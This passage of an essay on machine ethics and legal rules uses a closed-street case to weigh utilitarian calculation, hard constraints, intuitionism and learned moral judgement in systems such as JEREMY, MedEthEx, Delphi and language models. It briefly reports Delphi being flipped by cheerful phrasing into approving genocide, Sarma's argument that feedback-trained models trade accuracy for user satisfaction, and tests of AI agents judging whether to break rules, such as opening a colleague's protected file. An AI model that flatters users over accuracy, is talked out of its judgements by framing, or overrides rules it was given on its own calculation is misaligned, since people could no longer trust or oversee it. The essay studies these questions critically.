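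### From Bentham to a working program

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that moral and political truths need "investigations as severe as mathematical ones". He had planned the book as the introduction to a penal code, and its fourth chapter gives lawmakers a procedure for judging an act. They start with one person whom the act affects and list each pleasure and pain it would cause that person. They value each by how intense, long, certain and near it is, and by whether more pleasure or more pain will follow from it. They then subtract the pains from the pleasures, repeat the process for everyone affected, and total the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to do all this before every "legislative or judicial operation", but he thought people's judgements would be more exact the closer they came to it.

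*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that carries out a simplified utilitarian calculation. For each possible action, the user names the people affected and picks one of five grades of pleasure or displeasure (from 2 to −2) and one of three grades of likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2) for each person. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. The paper concludes that a machine can follow utilitarian theory at least as well as a person who has the same data, because it can do the arithmetic exactly, treat everyone impartially and consider every option.

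Getting the data is harder. For the doctor's car, a user might rate the patient's survival as "very pleasurable" but "not very likely" to depend on the short cut (2 × 0.2 = 0.4), and an injury to a pedestrian as "very displeasurable" and "not very likely" (−2 × 0.2 = −0.4). Taking the short cut then scores 0, the same as staying out, so JEREMY rates the two as equally correct. If a second pedestrian were at the same risk, JEREMY would select staying out. The lowest likelihood a user can enter is 0.2, whether they mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. A finer scale would fix this, but someone would have to supply finer estimates.

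### The street case in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose driving down the closed street adds a 0.001 chance of injuring a pedestrian, and the town values that harm at £500,000. The expected cost of entering is 0.001 × £500,000 = £500. Suppose also that arriving six minutes earlier adds 0.10 to the patient's chance of survival, and the town values a life at £5 million. The expected benefit is 0.10 × £5,000,000 = £500,000. The benefit is a thousand times the cost, so the driver should enter.

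The same calculation works for the ambulance on a social call, which was a hard case for the Kantian test. Driving through would add the same £500 of risk and save the driver a few minutes, worth perhaps £5, so the ambulance should go round. This reasoning also lets in the neighbour with the defibrillator but not the doctor on the way to a routine blood-pressure check, and none of the three cases needs a written exception.

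But the system cannot verify which emergencies are real. If it admits everyone who claims one, every entry costs £500 and only the genuine ones bring £500,000. If g is the share of claims that are genuine, the benefits of admitting everyone exceed the costs when g × £500,000 is more than £500. On these figures, the system should admit everyone if more than 1 claim in 1,000 is genuine, even though almost all of the drivers may be lying.

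That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed values:

| Assumptions | Cost of each entry | Benefit of each genuine entry | Genuine claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £500 | £500,000 | more than 1 in 1,000 |
| Earlier arrival adds only 0.001 to the chance of survival | £500 | £5,000 | more than 1 in 10 |
| Entry adds a 0.01 chance of killing a pedestrian | £50,000 | £500,000 | more than 1 in 10 |
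| Both changes | £50,000 | £5,000 | admitting claimants never pays |

The second row might describe a patient whom paramedics are already treating, and the third a street outside a school at closing time. A system that used the same figures everywhere would be badly wrong on some streets, and the error would be hard to notice because the totals would look exact.

Admitting everyone who claims an emergency would also change how drivers behave. Suppose the town has ten genuine emergencies a year, worth £5 million in total. The policy then breaks even at 10,000 entries a year, or about 27 a day, and late commuters could supply those once they learned that a claim was enough to get in. Act and rule utilitarians might therefore disagree about the policy. An act utilitarian would consider each car separately and admit it even if the claim had only a tiny chance of being true. A rule utilitarian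 would also count the drivers the policy attracts, and might prefer to admit claimants but fine those who cannot later produce the log of an emergency call.

Courts sometimes use this kind of calculation. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand held that an owner is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. A machine that used Hand's formula to decide what "reasonable care" required would be applying a legal test. The street sign, however, is a rule that doesn't call for a calculation. A utilitarian system that ignored the sign whenever it found that entry would do more good would be replacing the town's norm with its own, unless the law allowed this, for example through a defence of necessity.

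### Setting the fine

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) takes an economic approach to enforcement, which in its simplest form sets a fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If parking in a loading bay costs other people £50 on average, and wardens catch one offender in four, the fine should be 50 / 0.25 = £200. A driver who parks there then faces an expected fine of 0.25 × £200 = £50, which equals the harm. Drivers who care only about the expected fine will park there only if parking is worth more than £50 to them. A machine could apply this formula easily, and Solum's imaginary Shanghai traffic authority takes a similar approach, setting its fines by experiment.

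A fine of this kind works like a price. If a camera catches every car that enters the closed street and each entry does £500 of harm, the fine is £500, and the doctor's driver should enter and pay it. The patient gets help without an exemption in the by-law, but the driver pays £500 for doing the right thing.

The formula also allows a town to save money by employing fewer wardens. If they caught only one offender in a hundred, a £5,000 fine for the loading bay would in theory deter drivers just as well. Economists have since pointed out that this gamble harms people who dislike risk, so a lower fine with more enforcement may be better overall. The formula also has no term for justice, and most people would call £5,000 an unjust penalty for £50 of harm.

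### Legal norms as preferences

*Normative active inference* also starts from the economic analysis of law, which assumes that people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences. It considers three ways a law might affect that choice. The law might change what people want, although a teenager who hears that the drinking age has dropped to 14 does not suddenly prefer beer to chocolate. It might change what they believe will happen if they act. Or it might set a context in which they want different things, much as people prefer ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. The researchers based their self-driving car on the third idea.

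The car has to decide whether to move into the right-hand lane. It cannot observe the legal context directly, so it infers it from whether the centre line is solid or dashed and whether it hears a siren. It starts with an 87.5% probability that the situation is normal. The researchers gave it a mild preference for reaching the right-hand lane in normal conditions, a much stronger one in an emergency, and a constant aversion to other drivers' honking, which it expects if it crosses a solid line. It then favours the plan whose predicted results best fit these preferences and leave the least ambiguity.

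The simulation covered seven combinations of line and siren, with ten decisions in each. At a solid line, the car kept its lane when there was no siren and crossed, despite the honking, when there was one. It crossed a dashed line with or without a siren. When the line changed from solid to dashed partway, the car waited for the dashed section before crossing if there was no siren, but crossed early if there was one. Its confidence in its plan stayed low without a siren and rose once a siren had made the context clear. The researchers suggest that a coloured light on the roof could show this confidence to other drivers.

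The simulation shows that a system can follow a rule and its exception by maximising one set of preferences. It is weak evidence for anything broader, because the researchers set the numbers by hand for a single manoeuvre. The car crosses because they made the emergency preference strong enough to outweigh the honking. They suggest that later versions could learn the numbers from local habits, such as whether pedestrians wait at a red light when the road is empty. But Kim and colleagues object that people's behaviour does not settle how they ought to act.

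The car also maximises its own preferences, which may not match everyone's welfare. In normal conditions, only the honking keeps it from crossing a solid line, so if it learned that nobody honks at 3 a.m., it would have no reason not to cross. A similar module for the closed street that relied on sirens would share the sign's weakness, because the doctor's car has no siren and an ambulance driver can sound one on the way to see a friend.

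### Whose welfare counts, and how to measure it

The sum for the doctor's car included only the patient and the pedestrians. The town might also count the residents who enjoy the quiet, the patient's family and drivers from the next town. The case of the vet on the way to the collapsed police horse would depend on whether animals count. The formula adds up whatever the designers include, so they have to decide who counts before the machine can calculate anything.

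Regulatory AI systems that weigh consequences also have to measure welfare. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) argues that Bentham seriously meant to calculate the pains and pleasures that rules produce. But he also knew that these are subjective, that a legislator can observe them only indirectly, and that they typically depend on people's beliefs and attitudes. A speed camera, for example, can measure a car's speed to the nearest mile per hour, but it can't measure how much the car frightens people.

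Adding one person's welfare to another's raises another problem. In their work on measuring pleasure, Skyrms and Narens hold that a total is meaningful only if the result does not depend on arbitrary choices of scale. Suppose a driver rates opening the street at 7 and closing it at 3, while a resident rates opening it at 2 and closing it at 5. Opening wins by 9 to 8. If the resident had used units a tenth of the size, the resident's ratings for the same feelings would be 20 and 50, and closing would win by 53 to 27.

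Skyrms and Narens point out that multiplying avoids this problem if each scale has a natural zero between pleasure and pain. In the example, closing the street wins by 15 to 14 on the first scale and by 150 to 140 on the second. But Bentham's theory calls for a sum, and a product gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

The street calculation used pounds because money provides a common unit. But people's willingness to pay depends on how much they have, so a system that relied on it would value a rich driver's minutes above a poor driver's. A town can avoid this by setting one value for every life and another for every minute. Setting those values is a political choice, but residents can at least see the figures and argue about them.

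The decision also depends on the attitude to risk. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) compares maximising expected utility with choosing the option that has the best worst case. The two methods take about the same computing time but can lead to different choices. If the driver stays out, the worst outcome is the patient's death, a loss of £5 million. If the driver enters, the worst outcome is that the patient still dies and the car also injures a pedestrian, a loss of £5.5 million. A system that compared only worst cases would therefore keep the doctor out, given the same facts and values.

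### Rights

Suppose the camera breaks and late drivers start using the closed street. The town could deter them by publicly fining a driver who was never there. If nobody found out, one innocent person would lose £500 and the town might avoid a serious accident. An act-utilitarian system would recommend the fine. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) notes the common criticism that judging by results can justify troubling acts.

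Rule utilitarians argue that letting officials fine innocent people whenever it seemed useful would do more harm than good, because nobody could trust a fine. They conclude that a machine should follow a rule against fining innocent people. This rule gives the right verdict in any realistic case, but critics object to the reason for it. It makes an innocent person's protection depend on the rule's effects, while most people think that person has a right not to be fined for something they did not do.

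Anderson and colleagues gave up on JEREMY's theory because of cases like killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which a stronger duty can override. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, so the team built a second program, MedEthEx, to learn from ethicists' verdicts which duty should take priority.

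MedEthEx covers cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores both options on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. In one of its training cases, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The correct answer is to accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die. Training on four of the 18 possible cases gave the program a principle that covered the rest. The team found that giving each duty a fixed weight could not capture how the duties relate to one another.

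This is a good result for a machine that balances duties, though the team chose the field partly because ethicists agree more about it than about others. The program also moves away from utilitarianism, because its principle comes from verdicts that people reached by other means.

### The cost of the calculation

Even when the values are agreed, the system has to finish its calculation in time. Stenseke works out how the effort grows with the size of the problem. Judging single actions is easy, because if the system can look up the value of each one, twice as many actions take about twice as long. Comparing combinations of actions is much harder, because each further action roughly doubles the number of combinations. Four possible actions allow 15 combinations, or 64 plans if their order matters. A traffic system that could open or close each of 30 streets would have more than a billion (2³⁰)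 arrangements to compare.

Predicting the results is harder still. Programs often represent causes with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of one event depends on others. Stenseke cites proofs that calculating probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, even approximately. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method can stay fast on every network as the networks grow. Planning indefinitely far ahead with only partial information about the situation is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve all such problems. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

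Human judges are not perfect utilitarians either, so this does not show that a machine would do worse. The results also describe the worst case. Stenseke acknowledges that small problems are manageable and that simple networks allow fast answers, although such networks may misrepresent the real causes. The doctor's driver has two options, so the difficulty there is getting good estimates. Complexity is a more serious obstacle to Casey and Niblett's microdirectives, because a machine giving every driver a separate command would have to consider how each command affected everyone else.

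The machine could instead approximate the best decision. Stenseke notes that Bentham and the other classical utilitarians offered their principle as a standard for judging decisions and did not require anyone to run the calculation each time. But someone must decide how good the approximation has to be. If the best decision is worth 100 and the system can only find one worth 50, complexity theory provides no way to judge whether that is acceptable.

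In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe how a system with limited computing power must approximate by deciding how many people and relationships to represent separately (breadth) and how far ahead to look (depth). In the simplest version of their model, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth the system can reach. They call the loss from approximating moral regret, which is the value of the best possible action minus the value of the one the system chose.

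One example is an online network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" between the groups. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better (−0.088 against −0.297). If the moderator looks ten steps ahead, sanctioning only the extremists scores better (−0.581 against −0.715), because resentment builds up later, and this remains true however much further ahead the moderator looks. Sanctioning all three loses about 0.32 in the long run. A system that grouped the three users together would lose the same amount, because it could not treat them differently. In the street case, a system that grouped the doctor's car with all other private cars would make a similar mistake.

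The model assumes that the true values and causes are known, so regret is easy to calculate in the example. If a town knew them, it would have little need for an approximation. The model is more useful for explaining why a system fails than for showing that it has succeeded.

Rules can also save computing time. Kanwal and colleagues treat duties as limits that remove options before the search begins. *Normative active inference* mentions a similar idea from economics, that people follow a rule when working out a better answer would take more effort than it is worth. An ambulance driver who always takes the permitted route does not have to calculate which way to turn at each corner.

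A utilitarian who adopts rules for this reason has to explain what the system should do when breaking a rule seems better. If it makes an exception every time, it is back to calculating act by act. If it always follows the rule, it will sometimes choose what it calculates to be the worse result by utilitarian standards. Following the rule still makes some sense for a machine, because its estimate may be wrong and, if it made exceptions, thousands of late drivers would have a reason to feed it false information.

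### Whether an optimiser can treat a norm as a boundary

Some norms, such as the rule against fining innocent people, seem to rule out weighing consequences. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) says that utilitarian methods balance values while duty-based ethics needs absolute boundaries, and that the two need different computer architectures. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a system based on optimisation cannot respond to norms at all.

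Sarma argues that a system can respond to norms only if it holds some boundaries that no benefit can outweigh and stops when it detects that it is about to cross one. Sarma's main target is language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and training pushes the first model towards higher scores. Because the score combines accuracy, politeness and safety, Sarma argues, the system will give up accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101. It also never stops in the sense Sarma requires, because a refusal is only the output that scored highest.

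The point about trading holds for any system that adds up values. In the street case, the danger to pedestrians costs £500 per entry. A coach carrying 60 late commuters who each value the time saved at £10 gains £600, so the system would let it enter, even though no single commuter has a good reason to endanger anyone.

The argument may not apply to every trained system. Sarma defines the target as a system in which maximising determines every step. A trained language model normally produces text from what it has learned, without searching for the answer with the highest reward. Sarma makes a similar distinction for humans. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for fitness, but people do not pursue fitness in everything they do. If selection can produce people who hold firm boundaries, Sarma needs a further reason why training could not produce machines that do.

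Designers can also keep the boundary separate from the sum that the system maximises. With a hard constraint, the system first removes every forbidden option and then maximises over the rest. A forbidden option never receives a score, so it stays excluded whether 60 commuters are affected or 60,000. With a strict priority ordering, the system instead compares options on the most important value, such as safety, and considers the next value only to break ties.

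Sarma answers that a hard constraint is external management, and that a system that needs one has no norms of its own. That may affect whether we should call the machine an agent. But a driver who never entered the street mainly cares that the system cannot fine them, and an external constraint can protect them as well as an internal one. Sarma's stronger objection is that a list of forbidden options covers only what its designers foresaw, which is the difficulty Hart found in general words.

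Both designs have trouble with small risks. A constraint never to endanger a pedestrian would forbid driving, since every journey carries some risk. A strict ordering that put pedestrians first would keep the doctor out to avoid a 0.001 chance of injury, because it considers other values only when the options are equally safe. The designers can fix this by ignoring risks below some threshold, say 1 in 500. Sarma takes such thresholds as proof that the system is trading values after all. In a sense it is, but the town makes that trade once and in public, and the system then keeps to it however many commuters are delayed. Legislators make the same kind of trade when they set a speed limit above walking pace.

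Many norms should not be absolute. The street closure is a defeasible rule, and a system that treated it as absolute would fine the doctor's driver. The designers must therefore decide which norms to leave open to weighing, and they cannot derive that decision from the expected-utility formula.

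## Recognising exceptions and the intuitionist objection

A traffic warden who stops the doctor's car and hears about the heart attack will probably wave it through before working out why. Intuitionists think the warden needs neither a maxim nor a calculation, because people see that a case is an exception much as they see that a face is angry. If they are right, a designer who gives a machine only rules and utilities has left out the ability people mostly rely on to recognise exceptions.

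### Two intuitionisms and two objections

Intuitionism in psychology is a claim about what causes moral judgements. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that quick intuitions cause them and that people mostly reason afterwards, when someone asks them to explain. Haidt compares a person reasoning about a moral question to a lawyer building a case, not a judge looking for the truth.

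This leads to the objection that a machine built from people's stated reasons can miss the judgement behind them. Suppose the warden writes in the log, "Let through because the passenger was a doctor," and a programmer turns the entry into a rule. Like the doctors' exemption in the street program, the rule admits the doctor on the way to a routine blood-pressure check and turns away the neighbour with the defibrillator, although the warden would have decided both cases the other way.

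Intuitionism in ethics is a claim about moral knowledge. W. D. Ross, whose idea that a stronger duty can override a weaker one shaped the MedEthEx program, thought it self-evident that people have duties to keep promises and not to harm others. But he did not think the same of which duty is weightier when two conflict, and he offered no formula for deciding. He thought people have to study the particular case and judge, and that they may get it wrong. In the street case, the duty to help the patient conflicts with the duties to obey the law and to protect pedestrians. If Ross is right, no general procedure ranks these duties, so a programmer cannot supply one.

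The two objections are independent. Haidt describes how people judge but does not recommend it, and he cites evidence that following intuitions has led to bad and even disastrous results in public health and injury law. A designer could accept Haidt's whole theory and still conclude that the machine should reason better than the warden, so the first objection also depends on the premise that the warden's intuitions are worth copying. Ross's objection would hold however the warden's mind worked.

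### The evidence that judgement comes first

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many end up saying they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

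*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) gave this state its name. The interviewer argued against each reason participants offered. At first 20% of them said the siblings' behaviour was acceptable, and by the end 32% did, so most kept their verdict. The study had only 30 participants and was published as a university report. Haidt also cites a larger body of work, including a comparison of Americans and Brazilians who judged acts such as eating one's dead pet dog. In that comparison, how much an act would bother people predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it harmed anyone. Even so, Haidt presented the theory as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

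Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the participants had good reasons. They asked 24 students how believable the story was. The students largely accepted that the siblings would keep the secret, but across the team's studies people tended to doubt that the sex would be harmless. An interviewer who insists that no harm was done stops participants from using this reason but doesn't refute it. Participants may also have held a principle that applies even when no harm is done, such as a rule against sex between relatives. When the team allowed for both possibilities, their estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

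Later results are mixed. Stanley (2019) found that people judged taboo acts more harshly after a prompt about harms that could have happened but did not, which suggests that reasons affect such judgements. But *Reasons or Rationalisations* found that few people applied harm-based reasons consistently across contexts, and it again found some dumbfounding. The most cautious conclusion is that people sometimes keep a verdict after losing their reasons for it, at least when the subject is taboo.

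The doctor's car is a different kind of case, because a good reason for admitting it comes to mind at once. The log entry described that reason too narrowly, as "a doctor" instead of "medical help that cannot wait", which misled the programmer. This could happen whether the reason came before or after the judgement. A designer can find the mistake by checking whether the stated reason predicts the warden's next fifty decisions, without knowing which came first.

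### Fast and slow thinking

According to dual-process theories, people have two ways of deciding. System 1 is fast and automatic, and people are aware only of its result. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people can put its steps into words. Haidt accepts the distinction but thinks people mostly use System 2 to defend what they have already decided through System 1. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularised the two terms, credits System 2 with more power to correct mistakes.

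Researchers disagree about which system finds exceptions. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) summarises the usual moral version of the theory, in which System 1 applies simple rules such as "no stealing" and System 2 weighs outcomes. Awad, Levine and colleagues propose that people also use System 2 to work out when to override a rule. On this account, the warden's first reaction would be "no private cars", and finding the exception would take some thought. Haidt's theory suggests the opposite order.

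González Lagier (2023), in *Intuitionism, Practical Reasoning and Defeasibility*, lists differences that Haidt drew between intuition and reasoning. According to the list, reasoning can run on any machine that follows the right rules, while intuition depends on the brain and body that produce it. In 2001 this seemed to put intuition beyond machines. But the list also describes intuition as fast, parallel and based on pattern matching, with only the result open to inspection. This reasonably describes a trained neural network too, except that the network has no body, and how much the body matters is a question for the embodied view.

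### The judge's hunch

The American judge Joseph Hutcheson made a similar claim about law in a 1929 lecture, "The Judgment Intuitive". He had once thought of a judge's mind as a "cold logic engine" that applied rules and precedents. As a judge, however, he decided difficult cases by studying all the material, brooding over it and waiting for a hunch. He concluded that "the judge really decides by feeling, and not by judgment", and that the reasoning appears only in the written opinion.

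In *Intuition*, a chapter of *The Legal Mind*, the legal philosopher Bartosz Brożek examines a case that Hutcheson had decided the year before. A ship called the Hornby Castle was overtaking a barge in the Houston ship channel while another vessel, the Cody, approached from the other direction. The Castle signalled how it would pass them both, but swung too wide around the barge and hit the Cody while in danger of running aground. The Cody's lawyer blamed the Castle's pilot for not keeping to the signals. The Castle's lawyer replied that, by custom, danger cancels such an agreement and the ship that is not in danger must avoid the collision. Hutcheson held that whoever had irresponsibly created the danger was at fault. If a hunch led him to that ruling, it was a sense of which side was in the right.

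Psychologists call a quick verdict intuition and the sudden discovery of a new solution insight. Brożek finds both in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1932. Mrs Donoghue became ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. Her friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, and the law at the time required one. The House of Lords still found for her by three votes to two. Lord Atkin argued that the existing negligence cases were all instances of a general duty to take care not to injure one's "neighbours", meaning people whom one's acts can foreseeably affect. The judges needed to feel both that someone should pay and that liability would fit the rest of the law.

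Brożek thinks intuition is quite reliable in typical circumstances but questionable when a problem is abstract or atypical. This is a problem for anyone who relies on intuition to find exceptions, which are atypical almost by definition. Intuition may still be reliable in the doctor's case, which is unusual only as a traffic case, because everyone understands rushing to help a dying person. The ambulance on a social call is harder to detect by intuition because it looks like every other ambulance the warden has let through, so nothing would prompt the warden to suspect a difference.

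González Lagier considers a theory on which a legal case is abnormal only because it strikes people as abnormal, with a feeling of surprise to alert them. The theory could support three claims of increasing strength:

1. A feeling alerts the judge that a rule may not suit the case.
2. An exception is, by definition, a case in which applying the rule feels wrong.
3. That feeling justifies setting the rule aside.

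González Lagier considers Haidt's account of how the feeling arises an unconfirmed hypothesis. Brain scans show strong activity in emotional areas when people consider moral dilemmas, but the judgement could cause the emotion, as when someone works out that an arrangement is unfair and then becomes indignant. The third claim has a deeper problem, because a fact about what people feel cannot by itself justify a norm. A warden may feel uneasy about fining a friend but not about fining a stranger in the same situation. A case counts as a legal exception only if something in the law supports it, such as the purpose of the closure or a defence of necessity.

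González Lagier also doubts that moral intuitions are innate. People may have absorbed them from society without hearing the reasons for them, and they sharpen them through study and practice. González Lagier is not writing about machines, but if wardens learn to recognise exceptions from the people around them, a machine might learn something similar from records of those people's decisions.

### Rules that people follow without knowing them

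The legal scholar John Mikhail offers a reply that would let rationalists explain intuition. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he adapts Noam Chomsky's theory of language and argues that people have a moral grammar, a set of rules that they apply without being aware of them. In the same way, English speakers can hear that "the chased cat dog the" is wrong even if they cannot state the rule it breaks.

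The main evidence comes from stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would permit a bystander to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most would not permit the bystander to stop it by throwing a man in front of it, and few can explain the difference. Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously sort each act into its means, ends and side effects, then apply rules such as the principle of double effect. This principle can permit a harm that is a side effect of achieving a greater good, but not a harm that is the means of achieving it. The death on the side track is a side effect, while the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley.

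If Mikhail is right, people who cannot explain their verdicts may still have inferred them from unconscious rules, which a programmer could encode once researchers had found them. The principle of double effect would let the doctor in, since the small danger to pedestrians is a side effect of trying to save a life. It would not excuse the ambulance driver, who creates the same danger to make a visit. But double effect concerns harm, and the town also has to know whether the exemption on its sign covers an off-duty ambulance, a question for which people are unlikely to have an unconscious rule.

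Finding the rules may also be unnecessary. Linguists have never written down a complete grammar of English, yet language models learned to write grammatical English from examples.

### Learning from verdicts

In 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. Nobody had programmed those exceptions. Human raters agreed with about 92% of its verdicts on test questions.

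Members of the public soon found that Delphi ranked people by race and approved of genocide if it made everybody happy. It had partly learned how acceptable excuses usually sound, so adding a cheerful phrase could reverse its verdict. Critics also objected that a single answer hid disagreement among the people who had supplied the judgements. Some of the same researchers later built Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation and can show that they conflict. People now mostly ask general-purpose chatbots moral questions, and these learn from far more varied text and from people's feedback.

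Delphi still provides good evidence that a machine can pick up familiar exceptions without explicit rules. Such a system would probably admit the doctor, because stories about rushing to save someone are common. It would probably also condemn the ambulance driver if told about the social call. If it saw only an ambulance on a camera, it would have no more information than the warden.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose choosing the judgements more carefully. They define a moral intuition as a moral judgement made automatically and with confidence, which excludes guesses and mere preferences. Researchers would collect intuitions in controlled experiments, perhaps using virtual reality, and try to reduce bias. For example, telling participants that a question is controversial can make them less overconfident. Experts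 would then look for principles that justify the intuitions and turn them into aims for the AI system.

They expect some disagreements to survive. They call a disagreement a reasonable intuition conflict if the two sides favour different cooperative views of how to use the technology, neither side's intuition results from bias, and both sides have compelling reasons. Politics should settle these conflicts. In the street case, the town council would have to choose if some residents wanted to admit any car carrying urgent medical help and others insisted on a complete closure because small children play there.

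This proposal largely concedes Ross's point that no procedure can rank the duties, since it leaves the ranking to a vote. That seems reasonable for a public street, and a vote gives the ranking an authority that a programmer lacks. The researchers still have a lot of power at the earlier stage, because they decide what counts as bias. A tendency to trust ambulance drivers more than private motorists, for example, might be a prejudice or a sensible response to experience. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes some norms, including those of liberal democracy.

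Cecchini (2026) argues in *Moral Intuition* that intuitions also control how much effort people spend, because an uncertain or conflicting intuition makes them stop and reflect. The book argues that current AI systems could have intuitions in this functional sense. Such a system could notice that the doctor's car was a doubtful case and refer it to a person, which the street program could not do with its fixed definition of an emergency vehicle. The AI system would let the ambulance straight through because that case raises no doubt.

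### When people accept a broken rule

Another approach is to model how people decide that breaking a rule is acceptable. Awad and colleagues studied the rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. The 25 scenarios took place at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom. In one, a customer who dropped a soup spoon wants a new one; in another, a diabetic urgently needs sugar; in a third, a traveller's flight leaves in three hours.

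Participants said whether the person could skip the queue. They also rated how much better or worse off this would leave the queue-jumper and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. The share who approved varied by degrees across the scenarios, whereas a simple rule such as "you may skip the queue if you don't want the main service" would have divided them into two clear groups. Ratings of what would happen if everyone did it tracked the verdicts most closely. The benefit to the queue-jumper made no detectable difference to the verdicts.

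The researchers take this as evidence that people think about outcomes and about what everyone could agree to. It made no difference whether participants gave the ratings before or after their verdicts, and the researchers suggest that people had already considered these things when reaching their verdicts. Haidt could reply that people judged first and then chose ratings to match. The study cannot rule this out, because it shows only that ratings and verdicts are correlated.

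The team represented the results as a network with three layers: the features of the scenario, people's evaluations of it, and the verdict. A direct link from a feature to the verdict represents fast thinking, and a path through the evaluations represents slow thinking. A similar network for the street would probably give a verdict in favour of admitting the doctor, because little would go wrong if everyone bringing urgent medical help drove in. It might also favour admitting the ambulance on a social call, since a town has few ambulances. Kant's test had the same problem. If 60% of residents approved of an entry, the network's output would include that figure but not whether 60% is enough. Awad and colleagues say clearly that they are describing what people think is right, not what is right.

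### What those affected would agree to

Levine and colleagues, whose team includes Choi, try to derive exceptions instead of collecting them. Their theory, resource-rational contractualism, builds on their view that a rule stands in for an agreement among everyone affected. When the rule fits badly, the system should spend more effort and simulate the negotiation. One way to score an arrangement x is to multiply the gains it brings to each of the N people affected, compared with having no agreement:

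Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

For the doctor's car, the result depends on whether people negotiate about a single entry or a standing exception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entry is worth 10 to the patient and the added risk is worth −0.01 to a pedestrian. If the two negotiate about this one entry, the pedestrian gains nothing and has no reason to agree without compensation. If they instead negotiate about a standing exception before either knows who will fall ill, each has an equal chance of being the patient or the pedestrian, so each expects to gain (10 − 0.01) / 2, or about 5. The product of their expected gains is about 25, and both agree.

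The ambulance driver could not get the same agreement for a visit to a friend. Residents accept the risk from ambulances because they may need one some day, but they gain nothing from the driver's visit. The theory therefore gives and explains the expected verdict in both versions of the street case.

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could reason this way. They gave four models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule, for instance by opening an unreachable colleague's protected file. In the easy half, breaking the rule would benefit only the rule-breaker, while in the hard half it would do minor harm but leave everyone better off. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. When models could choose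 either method, they tended to use negotiation mainly for the hard cases, and their accuracy stayed high.

The near-perfect scores show only that models can carry out the method, not that the method finds the exceptions a town ought to make. The researchers had marked as correct whichever answer brought mutual benefit, and the negotiation prompt told the models to look for mutual benefit.

The model was also told to apply a rule if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and to negotiate only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. The doctor's car meets both conditions for negotiating. The ambulance looks standard and little is at stake, so the model would apply the sign as written and let the ambulance in, although negotiation would have kept it out. Something has to identify a case as unusual before the method can derive an exception, and intuitionists said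 the rules left out this ability.

### What survives against systems that learn

The objection based on Haidt's theory is much weaker against a system that learns from what wardens did instead of what they wrote in the log. Such a system can copy their judgement without their explanations. It also copies their favouritism, so someone still has to decide which verdicts to trust. Language models are a mixed case because their training text contains many explanations as well as verdicts.

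Ross's objection still applies in a different form. Like a warden, a trained system doesn't need a procedure for ranking duties, but if none exists, nobody can use one to check the system's ranking in a new case. The same is true of human judges, but wardens make different mistakes from one another, while a town that installs one model on every street will get the same mistake everywhere.

Unfamiliar exceptions remain the main difficulty. Awad and colleagues point out that written rules fail when they are too general for an odd case, and that learned systems fail when an exception differs greatly from their training data. A system might admit the vet on the way to the police horse because the case resembles the doctor's, or fine the vet because no human life is at stake. In either case, it might not have detected what is new about the situation. More varied examples make such failures rarer,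 but only testing can show how rare. People may not do much better, if Brożek is right that intuition is least reliable in atypical cases.

Neither trained systems nor experienced wardens can tell that the ambulance is on a social call, because they can't see the purpose of its trip. The town could catch the driver without any intuition by comparing the ambulance's entries with the dispatch records.

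## Understanding people and situations and the embodied objection

Suppose the town puts an automatic barrier across the closed street, with a camera, a microphone and a regulatory AI system that decides whom to admit. The doctor drives up and says, short of breath, that a man at the far end has crushing chest pain. The man's wife rang the surgery instead of the ambulance service, so the town has no dispatch record to check. Within seconds the system has to interpret the plea, decide whether to believe it and weigh the man's life against the closure.

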